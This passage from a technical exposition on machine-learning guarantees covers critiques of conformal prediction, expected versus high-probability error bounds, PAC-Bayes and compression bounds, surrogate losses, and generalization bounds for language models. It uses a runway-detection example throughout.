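2. For each outcome it counts the calibration states with a score at least as high, adds one, and divides by three. It puts the outcome in the prediction set if the result is greater than α.
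3. For "safe" the result is always 1, so "safe" is always in the set. For "unsafe" it is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of the calibration states were unsafe.

If α is at least 2/3 and below 1, the possible results are:

| Calibration states | Probability | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | (1 − b)² | {safe} |
| One safe, one unsafe | 2b(1 − b) | {safe} |
| Both unsafe | b² | {safe, unsafe} |

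In this case the theorem's confidence, 1 − δ, is ε². Suppose ε is 80%, which gives a confidence of 64%, and the true value of b is 90%. The set {safe} contains the next outcome only 10% of the time, short of the required 20%. The set {safe, unsafe} always contains it, and the method returns that set with probability 0.9², or 81%. This is above 64%, so the theorem holds, but only because the method returns the set of all possible outcomes so often.

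Now suppose that one calibration state was safe and the other unsafe, so the method returns {safe}. This result does not justify 64% confidence that at most 80% of states are unsafe, because when b is 90%, that conclusion is false every time the method returns {safe}. Coppola and Mazo infer that the theorem guarantees the correctness of the prediction set but does not estimate b. They also simulated the example with 50,000 pairs of calibration states for each of 99 values of ε. When b was slightly above ε, every prediction set that met the required coverage excluded nothing.

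They recommend binomial confidence intervals instead, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval behind the running certificate. With these intervals, the guarantee is about b itself. Whatever the value of b, the interval contains it with probability at least 1 − δ.

Part of the critique is clearly right. Vovk's theorem requires fixing α and ε in advance, but Lin and Bansal's conformal proof sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of failures they observed. They also write that the safe share of their set of states follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. In conformal prediction, that distribution describes how coverage varies from one calibration set to another. The safe share of a fixed set of states does not vary with the sample, so giving it a distribution after seeing the data is a Bayesian step that needs a prior, and Lin and Bansal do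 not state one.

The numbers are more reliable than the derivation. Lin and Bansal's formula for ε is the Clopper–Pearson calculation, and it reproduces the running certificate when N = 299 and k = 0. Vincent and colleagues prove their limit on the failure probability directly from the binomial distribution and identify it as the Clopper–Pearson bound. They mention conformal prediction only in a closing remark, as another way to reach the same result. Switching to binomial intervals would therefore leave both formulas unchanged.

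Those formulas are valid for a set of states chosen before sampling. Chilakamarri and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the boundary of the safe set, and Lin and Bansal suggest searching for a set that meets a desired ε. If developers use the same samples to choose the set and to certify it, they need a further correction, as with any choice made after seeing the data.

The two-state example also counts less against conformal prediction than it appears to, because the Clopper–Pearson method behaves the same way. At 64% confidence, its upper limit on b is 40% after no failures, 80% after one and 100% after two. If b is 90%, the limit is correct only after two failures, which again happens 81% of the time, but a limit of 100% rules out nothing. The running certificate reaches its confidence level similarly, since a detector with a 1.5% error fails the test 98.9% of the time. None of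 these confidence levels is the probability that a favourable result is true.

Coppola and Mazo say their example disproves the closing remark by Vincent and colleagues. The example shows that one conformal statement, with ε fixed in advance, is not a confidence interval for b. But that statement does give a valid test, which accepts the claim "b is at most ε" when the set is {safe}. If the claim is false, the test accepts it with probability at most δ. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the smallest ε that passes this test when α is adjusted for each ε to keep δ at the chosen level. The remark is therefore defensible, although the step from a single test to an interval needs to be explicit.

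None of the criticized authors appears to have published a reply or correction. Later work on controllers still varies in how clearly it describes the guarantee. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses conformal prediction to check trajectories "with a desired confidence level", which could refer to a share of trajectories or of calibration sets. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) is more precise. It defines the coverage probability over the joint draw of the calibration set and the test point, and separately gives the distribution of coverage for a fixed calibration set.

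## Guarantees on average over training runs versus guarantees for one trained model

Some generalization bounds have no δ and limit the *expected error*, the true error averaged over all the training samples the developers might have drawn. An airline installs one detector, trained on one sample, and that detector's error can be far from the average.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish between how well a training procedure learns from n examples and how good one trained model is. They point out that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable. For example, researchers may claim that logistic regression performs well on a problem, but support the claim with a holdout test of a single fitted model.

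### Converting one kind of bound into the other

Suppose a training procedure has an expected error of 1%, averaged over runs that each use a fresh training sample. Every run might return a detector with a 1% error, or 99 runs out of 100 might return a perfect detector and the remaining run a detector that fails on every image.

By Markov's inequality, the share of training runs with a true error of at least t is at most the expected error divided by t. This is the ε/p calculation with training runs in place of inputs. If the expected error is 1%, up to 10% of runs can have an error of 10% or more. At 95% confidence, the inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 20%. To guarantee an error of at most 1% at that confidence this way, developers would need an expected error of at most 0.05%.

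The reverse conversion is cheaper. Suppose the true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample. With the zero-one loss, the error on an unlucky sample is at most 1, so

expected error ≤ (1 − δ) × ε + δ × 1 ≤ ε + δ.

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 6%. Developers can often get a lower figure, because many bounds hold for every δ, and lowering δ raises ε only slightly. For example, if training on 1,686 images always finds a model in the earlier class of 2^20 that scores perfectly on those images, the probability that its true error exceeds t is at most |H| × e^(−nt) for every t. Integrating over t gives an expected error of at most (ln|H| + 1)/n, or 0.88%. Both calculations need a loss with an upper limit, because otherwise a few unlucky samples could make the expected loss arbitrarily large.

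In their basic form, bounds that use *mutual information* also bound an expectation. Mutual information, written I, measures how strongly the trained model depends on its training sample. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the expected generalization gap is at most √(I/(2n)), which is 1% when I = 2 and n = 10,000. Markov's inequality does not apply directly to this result because the gap can be negative, so large positive gaps in some runs can cancel negative gaps in others.

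### Testing a model and testing a procedure

The running certificate applies to one trained model, because the developers froze the detector before they tested it. It gives almost no information about the procedure that produced the detector. If one training run in 100 produces a useless detector, the detectors from the other 99 runs will still pass the test, and their certificates will be true.

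Testing the procedure takes far more data. Developers could collect 299 separate training sets, train a detector on each and test each detector on one fresh image. If all 299 answers are right, the procedure's expected error is at most 1% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as before. With 10,000 images per training set, this takes about three million images. Luo and Barber study "black-box" tests, which may run the training procedure on any data but may not examine its code. They prove that any such test, even one that reuses data, has little power unless the available data are many times larger than one training set.

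### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

Split conformal prediction, the usual conformal method, uses a separate calibration set. Its coverage guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that the actual coverage is fixed once calibration is complete.

For i.i.d. data and scores without ties, coverage across calibration sets follows a known Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, the method uses the 901st smallest score. Coverage then averages 90%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. About 48% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 2% give coverage below 88%.

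Developers can turn this into a guarantee for their calibration set. At 95% confidence, the coverage is at least 88.4%. If they want coverage of at least 90% at the same confidence, they can use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, which makes the prediction sets somewhat larger. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution to choose the number of calibration examples for a stated confidence.

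The variation matters more when the accepted failure rate is small. The earlier runway example used the 297th smallest of 299 region sizes for a 1% failure rate. With that choice, about 42% of calibration sets give a failure rate above 1%, and the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 2.1%. Using the largest of the 299 sizes lowers this limit to 1%. The calculation is the same as for the running certificate, because the failure rate exceeds 1% only if none of the 299 images comes from the most difficult 1% of cases.

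### Conformal methods that reuse the training data

Split conformal prediction sets aside some examples for calibration, which leaves fewer for training. Other methods use every example for both. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) examines whether these methods also have *training-conditional coverage*, meaning that coverage is close to the target for most training sets. The table gives the limits on the failure rate for i.i.d. data.

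| Method | How it uses the data | Limit on average | Limit for the training set in hand, with probability 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Trains on some examples and calibrates on n₁ others | α | α + √(ln(1/δ)/2n₁) |
| Full conformal | Retrains on all n examples plus the new input, once for each candidate answer | α | None without further assumptions |
| Jackknife+ | Trains n models, each without one example | 2α | None without further assumptions |
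| CV+ | Trains K models, each without one group of m examples | 2α + √(2/n) | 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m) |

In split conformal prediction, the calibration errors are independent once the model is fixed, so a large calibration set reliably estimates the distribution of future errors. The same holds within each fold of CV+. In full conformal prediction and jackknife+, each example helps train the models tested on the other examples, so the errors are not independent.

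Bian and Barber construct a training algorithm to prove that this can lead to the worst case for full conformal prediction. They give each input a number on a clock face, with all numbers equally likely. To predict for an input, the algorithm adds the numbers of all the other examples around the clock. If the sum lands in a fixed sector covering slightly less than a fraction α of the clock, the prediction is absurdly high. Otherwise it is zero.

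The prediction for a new input depends on the sum over the whole training set, which is the same for every new input, so either all of these predictions are absurd or none are. The prediction for a training input depends on a sum that leaves out that input's own example. These sums are spread around the whole clock face, so most predictions on the training data are normal. When the predictions for new inputs are absurd, the method therefore still measures small errors on the training data and returns narrow intervals around the absurd predictions. This happens for a share of training sets close to α, and almost every interval is then wrong.

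The theorem shows that this share is at least α − 6√(ln n/n). For α = 10% and a million examples, that is at least 7.7% of training sets. With the same α and fewer than about 38,000 examples, the bound is negative, so the theorem does not show that any training set is bad.

Bian and Barber call such algorithms "extremely unrealistic", so they also ran a simulation with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. They used 500 examples, a 90% coverage target and between 125 and 1,000 input variables, with 200 trials for each number of variables. With 500 variables, full conformal prediction and jackknife+ failed on far more than 10% of test points in a large share of trials. With 125, 250 or 1,000 variables, their failure rates stayed close to 10%. They did worse with 500 because this regression becomes very sensitive to individual examples when the numbers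 of variables and examples are about equal.

Split conformal prediction stayed close to the target throughout, and CV+ stayed near or below a 10% failure rate. The theorem for CV+ is much weaker. With 500 examples in 20 groups, it guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 89%, at 95% confidence.

### When stability repairs the guarantee

The simulation suggested that full conformal prediction and jackknife+ might be safe with training algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that small changes to the training data barely change the predictions. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, prove this. For jackknife+, they define β as the average change in the prediction for a new input when m more examples join the training set. They also widen each interval by a small amount γ at both ends. Then, with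 probability at least 1 − 3δ − (2β/γ)^(1/3), the failure rate is below

α + 3√(ln(1/δ) / (2 × min(n, m))) + 2(2β/γ)^(1/3).

The cube roots make this a demanding condition. With α = 10%, δ = 1% and n = m = 10,000, the average change β must be at most one two-millionth of γ for the cube root to be 1%, even though the training set roughly doubles. The theorem then limits the failure rate to 16.6% with 96% confidence. Full conformal prediction has a similar theorem, which concerns changes in the predictions for inputs already in the training set. Liang and Barber also show that, as the sample grows, it is enough for the effect of adding a single example to shrink to zero.

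Developers would still have to show that their algorithm is stable. Mathematicians have proved stability for some methods, including ridge regression and bagging, which averages models trained on random subsamples. Using one of these methods is not enough, however, because Bian and Barber's failures occurred with ridge regression that had a penalty close to zero. Liang and Barber write that most modern algorithms are too complex for such proofs. They also cite Kim and Barber's 2023 result that, without assumptions, no test can certify stability from data much better than guessing. For a neural network such as the runway detector, split conformal prediction is therefore the safer choice.

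### An optimal average with bad runs

An algorithm can have the best possible expected error and still fail badly on some training sets. The *one-inclusion graph algorithm*, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced, learns a yes-or-no rule when some rule in a known class labels every example correctly. It predicts the label of each new input as follows.

1. It lists every way in which rules in the class can label the n training inputs and the new input together.
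2. If only one answer for the new input agrees with the training labels, it gives that answer.
3. If both answers agree with them, it looks up the answer in a table that its designers filled in beforehand.

Let d be the VC dimension of the class. The designers can fill in the table so that, for any n + 1 inputs, at most d of them would get a wrong answer when treated as the new input. Each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

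Many different tables meet this condition. In 2004, Warmuth conjectured that they all achieve the best possible high-probability bound, which is proportional to d/n + ln(1/δ)/n. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) disproved the conjecture. For most classes of practical interest, and for a wide range of δ, it constructs a table that gives an error of at least a constant times d/(nδ) with probability at least δ. (The theorem is printed with 1 − δ, but the proof establishes δ.) Up to a constant factor, this is as bad as Markov's inequality allows.

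Their simplest example has 2n equally likely inputs, and the right answer is always "no". The class contains this rule and every rule that gives "yes" for exactly one input, so d = 1. For any n + 1 inputs, the table may contain one wrong "yes". Placing these errors at random spreads them thinly over the training sets. Aden-Ali and colleagues instead use an error-correcting code to concentrate them on a few training sets. After training on one of these, the algorithm answers "yes" for every input it has not seen, which is half of all inputs. With n = 1,000, the expected error is below 0.1%, but at least one training set in 2,001 leads to an error of 50%. The bound on expected error is the same for both tables, so it gives designers no reason to prefer the random one.

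Developers can guard against bad runs by training several times on separate data. By Markov's inequality, a procedure with an expected error of 1% has an error of 2% or more in at most half of its runs. If developers train ten detectors on ten separate samples, the probability that all ten have an error of 2% or more is at most 1 in 1,024. They can then use holdout images to pick a good one. This requires ten training samples instead of one, plus the holdout images.

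### What cross-validation estimates

Developers with too little data for a holdout set often use *cross-validation*. They divide the data into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on nine of the parts. They test each model on the part left out of its training and average the ten errors. They then usually train a final model on all the data and report this average as its error, although they never tested that model.

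Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that a cross-validation result is better understood as an estimate of the expected error, averaged over possible training sets, than of the error of the one trained model. Their proof covers linear regression by least squares, with Gaussian noise of constant variance. There, for given inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. Suppose two teams measure the same inputs, but with separate random noise in the answers. The first team could estimate its own model's error just as well from the second team's cross-validation result as from its own.

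Cross-validation is still useful for judging the final model. If the number of model parameters stays fixed while the data grow, the difference between the final model's error and the expected error becomes negligible next to the uncertainty of the estimate. The difference matters when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples. Cross-validation also has a small bias, because each model it tests trains on less data than the final one. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that it therefore typically overestimates the error.

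The usual confidence intervals are a more serious problem. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification task with 90 examples and 1,000 input variables, and computed 90% intervals from the spread of the individual test errors. The intervals missed the model's true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. The standard formula treats the test errors as independent, but each example is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. They propose *nested cross-validation*, which repeats the procedure inside subsets of the data to estimate the real uncertainty. In their simulations, its intervals came close to the intended coverage in many cases where the usual ones failed.

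## Which predictor the bound covers

The certificate in the running example covers the detector that the developers froze and tested. Many of the tightest bounds computed for neural networks from training data instead cover a modified version of the network, such as a compressed copy or one with random noise in its weights. Such a bound does not apply if an airline installs the original network.

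### A fresh draw for every image

PAC-Bayes bounds cover a randomized predictor. In a neural network, the prior can be a normal distribution for each weight, centred on the weight's random starting value. The posterior gives each weight a new mean and spread. The runway software would draw new values for all its weights from the posterior for every image, and the bound would limit the error averaged over both images and draws.

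The software can therefore mark the same image differently each time. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient must receive one consistent answer. Developers who need consistency install a fixed model instead, and its error can differ substantially from the average.

Suppose the posterior puts 98% of its weight on a detector that never errs and 2% on one that errs on half of all images. The average error is 1%. If the system draws a new detector for each image, it has a 98% chance of being right even on an image that the bad detector gets wrong. If the developers instead draw one detector and install it, there is a 2% chance that the aircraft carries the one that is wrong on half of all images.

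The network with the mean weights can be worse than every network in the posterior. In some networks, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of the hidden units leaves every output unchanged. A posterior split equally between a perfect network and its sign-reversed copy has an average error of zero. But the mean weights are zero, so the mean network gives the same output for every image.

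### The 2017 result for handwritten digits

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed were the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. The task was to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 training images from MNIST. They trained six ordinary networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights. Starting from each one, they searched for a normal distribution over the weights that made the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. Widening the distribution brought it closer to the prior but caused more training errors, so the search had to balance the two.

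| | Range over the six networks |
|---|---|
| Test error of the original networks | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| Test error of the randomized networks | 3.2% to 3.5% |
| Bound for the randomized networks, at 96.5% confidence | 16.1% to 22.3% |

This was an advance, because bounds based on the VC dimension were vacuous by several orders of magnitude. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, which nobody can predict, their bound was vacuous, as it should be.

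They said that the result applied to the randomized networks and left the error of the mean network as an open question. The original weights lay well inside the region covered by the random weights. But a normal distribution gives zero probability to any single setting of the weights, so the original network could have misclassified every image without changing their average error. The evidence that it worked well came from the 10,000 test images. For a network with a 1.8% test error, those images support an upper limit of about 2.3% on its error, while the bound for its randomized version was 16.1%.

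Later researchers obtained tighter bounds, which Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute to choosing priors with part of the data, a step discussed in the section on choices made after seeing the data. These bounds often still applied to a randomized predictor. In *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for adversarial risk in stochastic neural networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, motivated by safety-critical applications, offer "robust risk certificates" against manipulated images. The certificates cover stochastic networks, so a developer who installs an ordinary network with the stochastic network's mean weights does not have one.

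### From the average to a majority vote

Developers can remove the randomness by letting all the models in the posterior vote, with their posterior weights. For a given image, let W be the share of the weight on models that get it wrong. A random draw errs on that image with probability W, so the randomized predictor's error is E[W], the average of W over images. The vote can err only when W is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality,

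error of the vote ≤ Pr(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ E[W] / (1/2) = 2 × E[W].

A 1% limit on the models' average error thus becomes a 2% limit on the vote's error. The vote's actual error depends on how the models' mistakes overlap. For example, suppose three detectors have equal weights and an average error of 1%. If each errs on a different 1% of images, the other two always outvote it, so the vote never errs. If two of them err on the same 1.5% of images and the third never errs, the vote is wrong on 1.5%.

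Leblanc and Germain replace the inequality with an exact relation. Let b be the average error of a random draw on the images that the vote gets wrong, and a its average error on the images that the vote gets right. Then

error of the vote = (E[W] − a) / (b − a).

With a = 0 and b = 1/2, the lowest values possible, this gives the factor of 2 again. Knowing the weights can raise the minimum for b. With three equally weighted voters, at least two must be wrong when the vote is wrong, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor falls to 1.5. In the paper's experiments, the resulting bounds were up to twice as tight as those from popular earlier methods, but the classifier was sometimes less accurate.

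Another approach accounts for how often the models err together. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) bounds the vote's error by four times the probability that two models, drawn independently by weight, both err on the same example. It applies Markov's inequality to W² instead of W, where W is the weighted share of models that err on an example. If 100 equally weighted detectors each err on a separate 1% of images, this bound is 0.04%, compared with 2% for the bound from W. The second-order bound is the worse of the two when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) notes that most PAC-Bayes analyses still do not directly control the generalization gap of the vote itself.

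The table shows how much the choice of predictor matters when the average error is at most 1%.

| What the airline installs | Highest error that the average allows |
|---|---|
| The randomized predictor, with a fresh draw for each image | 1% |
| The majority vote | 2% |
| One draw, kept permanently | 100%, although at most 5% of draws can have an error of 20% or more |
| The network with the mean weights | 100% |

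Linear classifiers with a normal posterior are an exception to the last row. Their mean weights give the same answers as the majority vote, so the limit is 2%.

### Bounds for one fixed model

*Disintegrated* PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a single model that the developers draw once from the posterior and keep. The failure probability δ includes the chance of an unlucky data sample and of an unlucky draw. These bounds use the drawn model's own training error, so a model that errs on half of all images would normally have a high training error and therefore a high bound.

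The version in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* is looser for two reasons. First, allowing for an unlucky draw adds ln(8/δ²)/n to the theorem's limit on the divergence between training error and true error. This term is about 0.002 when δ = 5% and n = 5,000. Second, the theorem replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In the form usually used here, the Rényi divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is twice the KL divergence.

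The second penalty is usually larger. With 5,000 examples, no training errors and a KL divergence of 100, a form of the PAC-Bayes bound that is tight at low error rates limits the average error to 2.1%. If the prior and posterior are normal distributions with the same spread, the disintegrated bound limits the error of the single draw to 4.2%. This bound holds only if developers keep the first draw or use a union bound to account for choosing among several. It does not cover the mean network, because that network was not drawn from the posterior.

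Bounds for the mean network usually rely on margins. If noise in the weights changes the output scores by at most a known amount, it cannot change an answer whose score leads the others by a large enough margin. A bound on the noisy network then gives a bound on the mean network. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that such bounds cannot be tighter than uniform convergence bounds, which cover many models at once. Derandomizing this way therefore loses much of PAC-Bayes's advantage over older methods.

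### Compressed networks and later changes

Compression bounds count the models that fit in a small file. If the developers fix the file format and a length of b bits in advance, the file can describe at most 2^b networks, so ln|H| is at most about 0.69b. In the earlier calculation, a network with a million 32-bit weights needed about 2.2 billion images. If a compressed version fits in 10,000 bits and makes no training errors, it needs about 693,000 images by the same formula.

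*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds so Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* achieves small sizes by confining the parameters to a linear subspace and quantizing them (rounding them to a limited set of values). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) extends compression bounds to language models. The next section discusses the loss for these models.

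The bound holds for the compressed network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that the relationship between the original and the modified network is "generally uncontrolled". Developers can install the compressed network, or they can bound the difference:

error of the original ≤ error of the compressed version + Pr(the two disagree).

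They can estimate the last term on fresh unlabeled images, which are cheaper to collect than labeled ones. For the runway detector, they need a rule for when two markings agree. If markings one pixel apart count as agreeing, they must certify the compressed version to a tolerance one pixel stricter.

If a detector changes after certification, for example because the developers round its weights to fit an aircraft's computer, the certificate does not cover the new version. The developers can still bound the rounded version's error rate by checking how often it agrees with the original. Suppose the original makes no errors on 368 labelled images, and the rounded version agrees with it on 368 fresh unlabelled ones. The first test limits the original's error rate to 1%, and the second limits the rate of disagreement to 1%, each at 97.5% confidence. The rounded version therefore errs on at most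 2% of images at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1% this way, the developers need 736 images in each test.

Testing the rounded version directly is usually better. If the test results did not influence the rounding, the developers can reuse the original 299 labelled images, because the rounded detector is also independent of them. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, is meant to change the model's answers, so agreement with the old version is the wrong thing to measure and the new version needs its own test. The simplest approach is to finish every planned change before certifying the exact version that will fly.

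### A claimed bound for unmodified networks

Than and Phan try to avoid the problem by bounding the error of the trained network as it is. Their theorem assumes i.i.d. data and a loss with an upper limit. The developers divide the data space into K regions, without using the training data or the trained model, and count the training examples in each region. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on the number of examples, how evenly they fall across the regions, and a few chosen parameters. It uses the region counts instead of a measure of the model's complexity.

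They applied the bound to 30 networks trained on ImageNet's 1,281,167 images, the largest with 645 million weights. With 200 regions around random centres, the limits ranged from 40.1% to 55.9% at a stated confidence of 95%, while the test errors ranged from 11.8% to 30.1%. Regions based on held-out images lowered the reported limits by about ten percentage points.

With the random regions, the bound adds the same 36.65 percentage points to every network's training error. The theorem allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, but it cannot hold for all such models. For example, a lookup table could store the right answer for every training image and give a wrong answer for all others. Its training error would be zero, so the bound would limit its true error to 36.65%. But its true error would be close to 100% if new images almost never repeat training images.

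The proof appears to fail where it fixes the trained model and then treats the training examples in each region as independent draws from D. Once the model is known, the examples are no longer independent draws from D. For example, the lookup table shows exactly which images were in the sample. The paper is a preprint, and developers should not use its figures as certificates.

That step would be valid if the images had played no part in training, but Hoeffding's inequality would then add only 0.11 percentage points instead of 36.65. For ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, the inequality adds 0.55 points. The limit for the network with the lowest test error is then 12.3%, without any change to the network, provided that nobody used those images to train or choose it. Than and Phan's limit for the same network, with random regions, is 42.2%.

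## Surrogate and bounded losses versus the error that matters

The running certificate uses the zero-one loss, so it bounds the error rate directly. Many theorems instead bound the average of some other loss, which may imply a useful bound on the error rate, a useless one, or none.

### Why theorems use other losses

The zero-one loss is hard to train on because a small change in a network's weights usually changes no answers. The loss then stays the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss that changes gradually with the weights.

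Many surrogates have no upper limit, which causes a different problem. Suppose a loss is one million on one image in 10,000 and zero on all others. Its average is 100, but in 97% of samples of 299 images, the loss is zero on every image. Hoeffding's inequality and similar results therefore require a loss with a known range. Researchers can clip the loss at a maximum or alter the model so that it cannot produce a very large loss.

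For a yes-or-no question, the common losses depend on the *margin* m, which is the model's score for "yes" when "yes" is right and the negative of that score when "no" is right. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

| Loss | Definition | m = −3 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 − m, or 0 if that is negative | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ramp | The hinge loss, clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
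| Margin loss with threshold 1 | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −ln(probability given to the right answer) | 3.05 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The last row assumes the model turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, so the right answer gets probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Natural logarithms give cross-entropy in *nats*, and base-2 logarithms in bits. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

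The hinge, ramp and margin losses are never below the zero-one loss, so an upper bound on the average of any of them also bounds the error rate. Cross-entropy in nats can fall below the zero-one loss, because it is only 0.693 at a margin of zero. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) uses the base-2 version, which equals 1 at that margin and so never falls below the zero-one loss.

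### From a cross-entropy bound to an error rate

Suppose the runway detector gives a probability to each position on a list and reports the most probable one.

1. If the reported position is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 1/2, because the probabilities add up to one.
2. The cross-entropy on that image is then at least ln 2.
3. The average cross-entropy is therefore at least ln 2 times the error rate, so the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by ln 2.

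A cross-entropy bound of 0.2 nats thus limits the error rate to 29%. A bound of 0.7 nats gives 101%, which rules out nothing. The developers would need a bound of 0.0069 nats to certify an error rate of 1% this way.

*Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) notes that conversions of this type can be loose. A detector that gives the right position a probability of 60% on every image makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.51 nats, which converts to a bound of 74% on the error rate. A second detector is certain and right on 99% of images but gives the right position a probability of one in a million on the rest. Its error rate is 1%, but its cross-entropy is 0.14 nats, which converts to a bound of 20%.

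If the developers clip the second detector's cross-entropy at ln 2, the average loss falls to 0.0069 nats and the converted limit falls to 1%. The conversion still works because every wrong answer still has a loss of ln 2. However, the clipped loss is less informative about confidence, because it is the same for a narrow mistake and a very confident one.

### Classification calibration

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) studied which surrogates lead to the right answers when training minimizes them completely. Let η be the probability that "yes" is right for a given input. If the model's score is a and the surrogate is φ, the expected loss on that input is

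η × φ(a) + (1 − η) × φ(−a).

The surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if, for every η other than 1/2, scores that favour the less likely answer cannot bring this expected loss down to its minimum. A convex surrogate is calibrated if its slope at a margin of zero is negative. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) applies this test to the logistic loss, the cross-entropy in the table, and the hinge loss also passes it.

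The *excess* loss is the average loss minus the lowest average any rule could achieve on D. For a calibrated surrogate, the 2006 theorem turns a limit on the excess surrogate loss into a limit on the excess error. With the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss. With cross-entropy in nats, it is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 nats therefore allows up to 20 percentage points of excess error, and the limit falls to one point only when the excess loss is down to 0.00005 nats.

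Developers cannot compute these limits for a certificate, because they do not know the lowest loss achievable on D. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) also points out that nobody minimizes a surrogate completely in practice. Even complete minimization can fail if the model class does not contain the best rule.

For example, suppose the right answer is always "yes", and each model multiplies one measurement by a weight w to get its score. The measurement is 1 in 90% of cases and −20 in the other 10%. Any positive w gives an error rate of 10%, and any negative w gives 90%. The average hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, where it is 0.945, while every positive w gives a loss above 1. Although the hinge loss is calibrated, minimizing it over this class selects a model that is wrong in 90% of cases, even with unlimited data.

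### The case for surrogates

Developers can still train on a surrogate. The running certificate, for example, is valid whatever loss they used in training.

A bound on a surrogate is also legitimate evidence if the developers state the conversion and accept the looser limit that results. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) separates the errors that arise in optimization, in generalization and in converting the surrogate into the binary loss. A generalization bound on the surrogate covers only the generalization error. A limit of 0.2 nats converts to an error rate of at most 29%, so developers who report it as 20% have left out the conversion.

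### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text, called its *context*. Its usual loss is the cross-entropy of the token that came next. Papers on these bounds report it in "bits per dimension", which here means bits per token. Random guessing among the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

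This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual token a probability close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues, whose 2023 paper extended compression bounds to language models, therefore smooth the predictions. They replace the model's probability p for each token with

(1 − α) × p + α/V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. At α = 10%, no GPT-2 token can cost more than about 19 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to any token's loss. The bound then applies to the smoothed model. Text sampled from that model would contain a completely random token about once every ten tokens, so nobody would want to install it. Smoothing does not change which token is most probable, so it leaves the *top-1 error*, the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong, unaffected.

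The 2023 paper treated whole documents as independent examples. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, the model had to fit in a very small file. The best upper bounds were 12.12 bits per token and a top-1 error of 96.41%, for a heavily compressed GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count tokens instead. Tokens in a document are not independent. But the difference between the loss on a token and its expected value, given the preceding text, averages zero whatever that text was. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences. For m tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ,

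average expected loss on the next token ≤ training loss + Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here Δ is the range of the smoothed loss, and P(h) is the model's weight in the Occam's Razor bound. This weight is larger for models that fit in smaller files. The paper applies the bound to GPT-2 and to Meta's LLaMA models, after rounding their parameters to a few bits each. The LLaMA limits in the table are for two-bit parameters and a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. All hold at 95% confidence.

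| Model | Limit on bits per token | Limit on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
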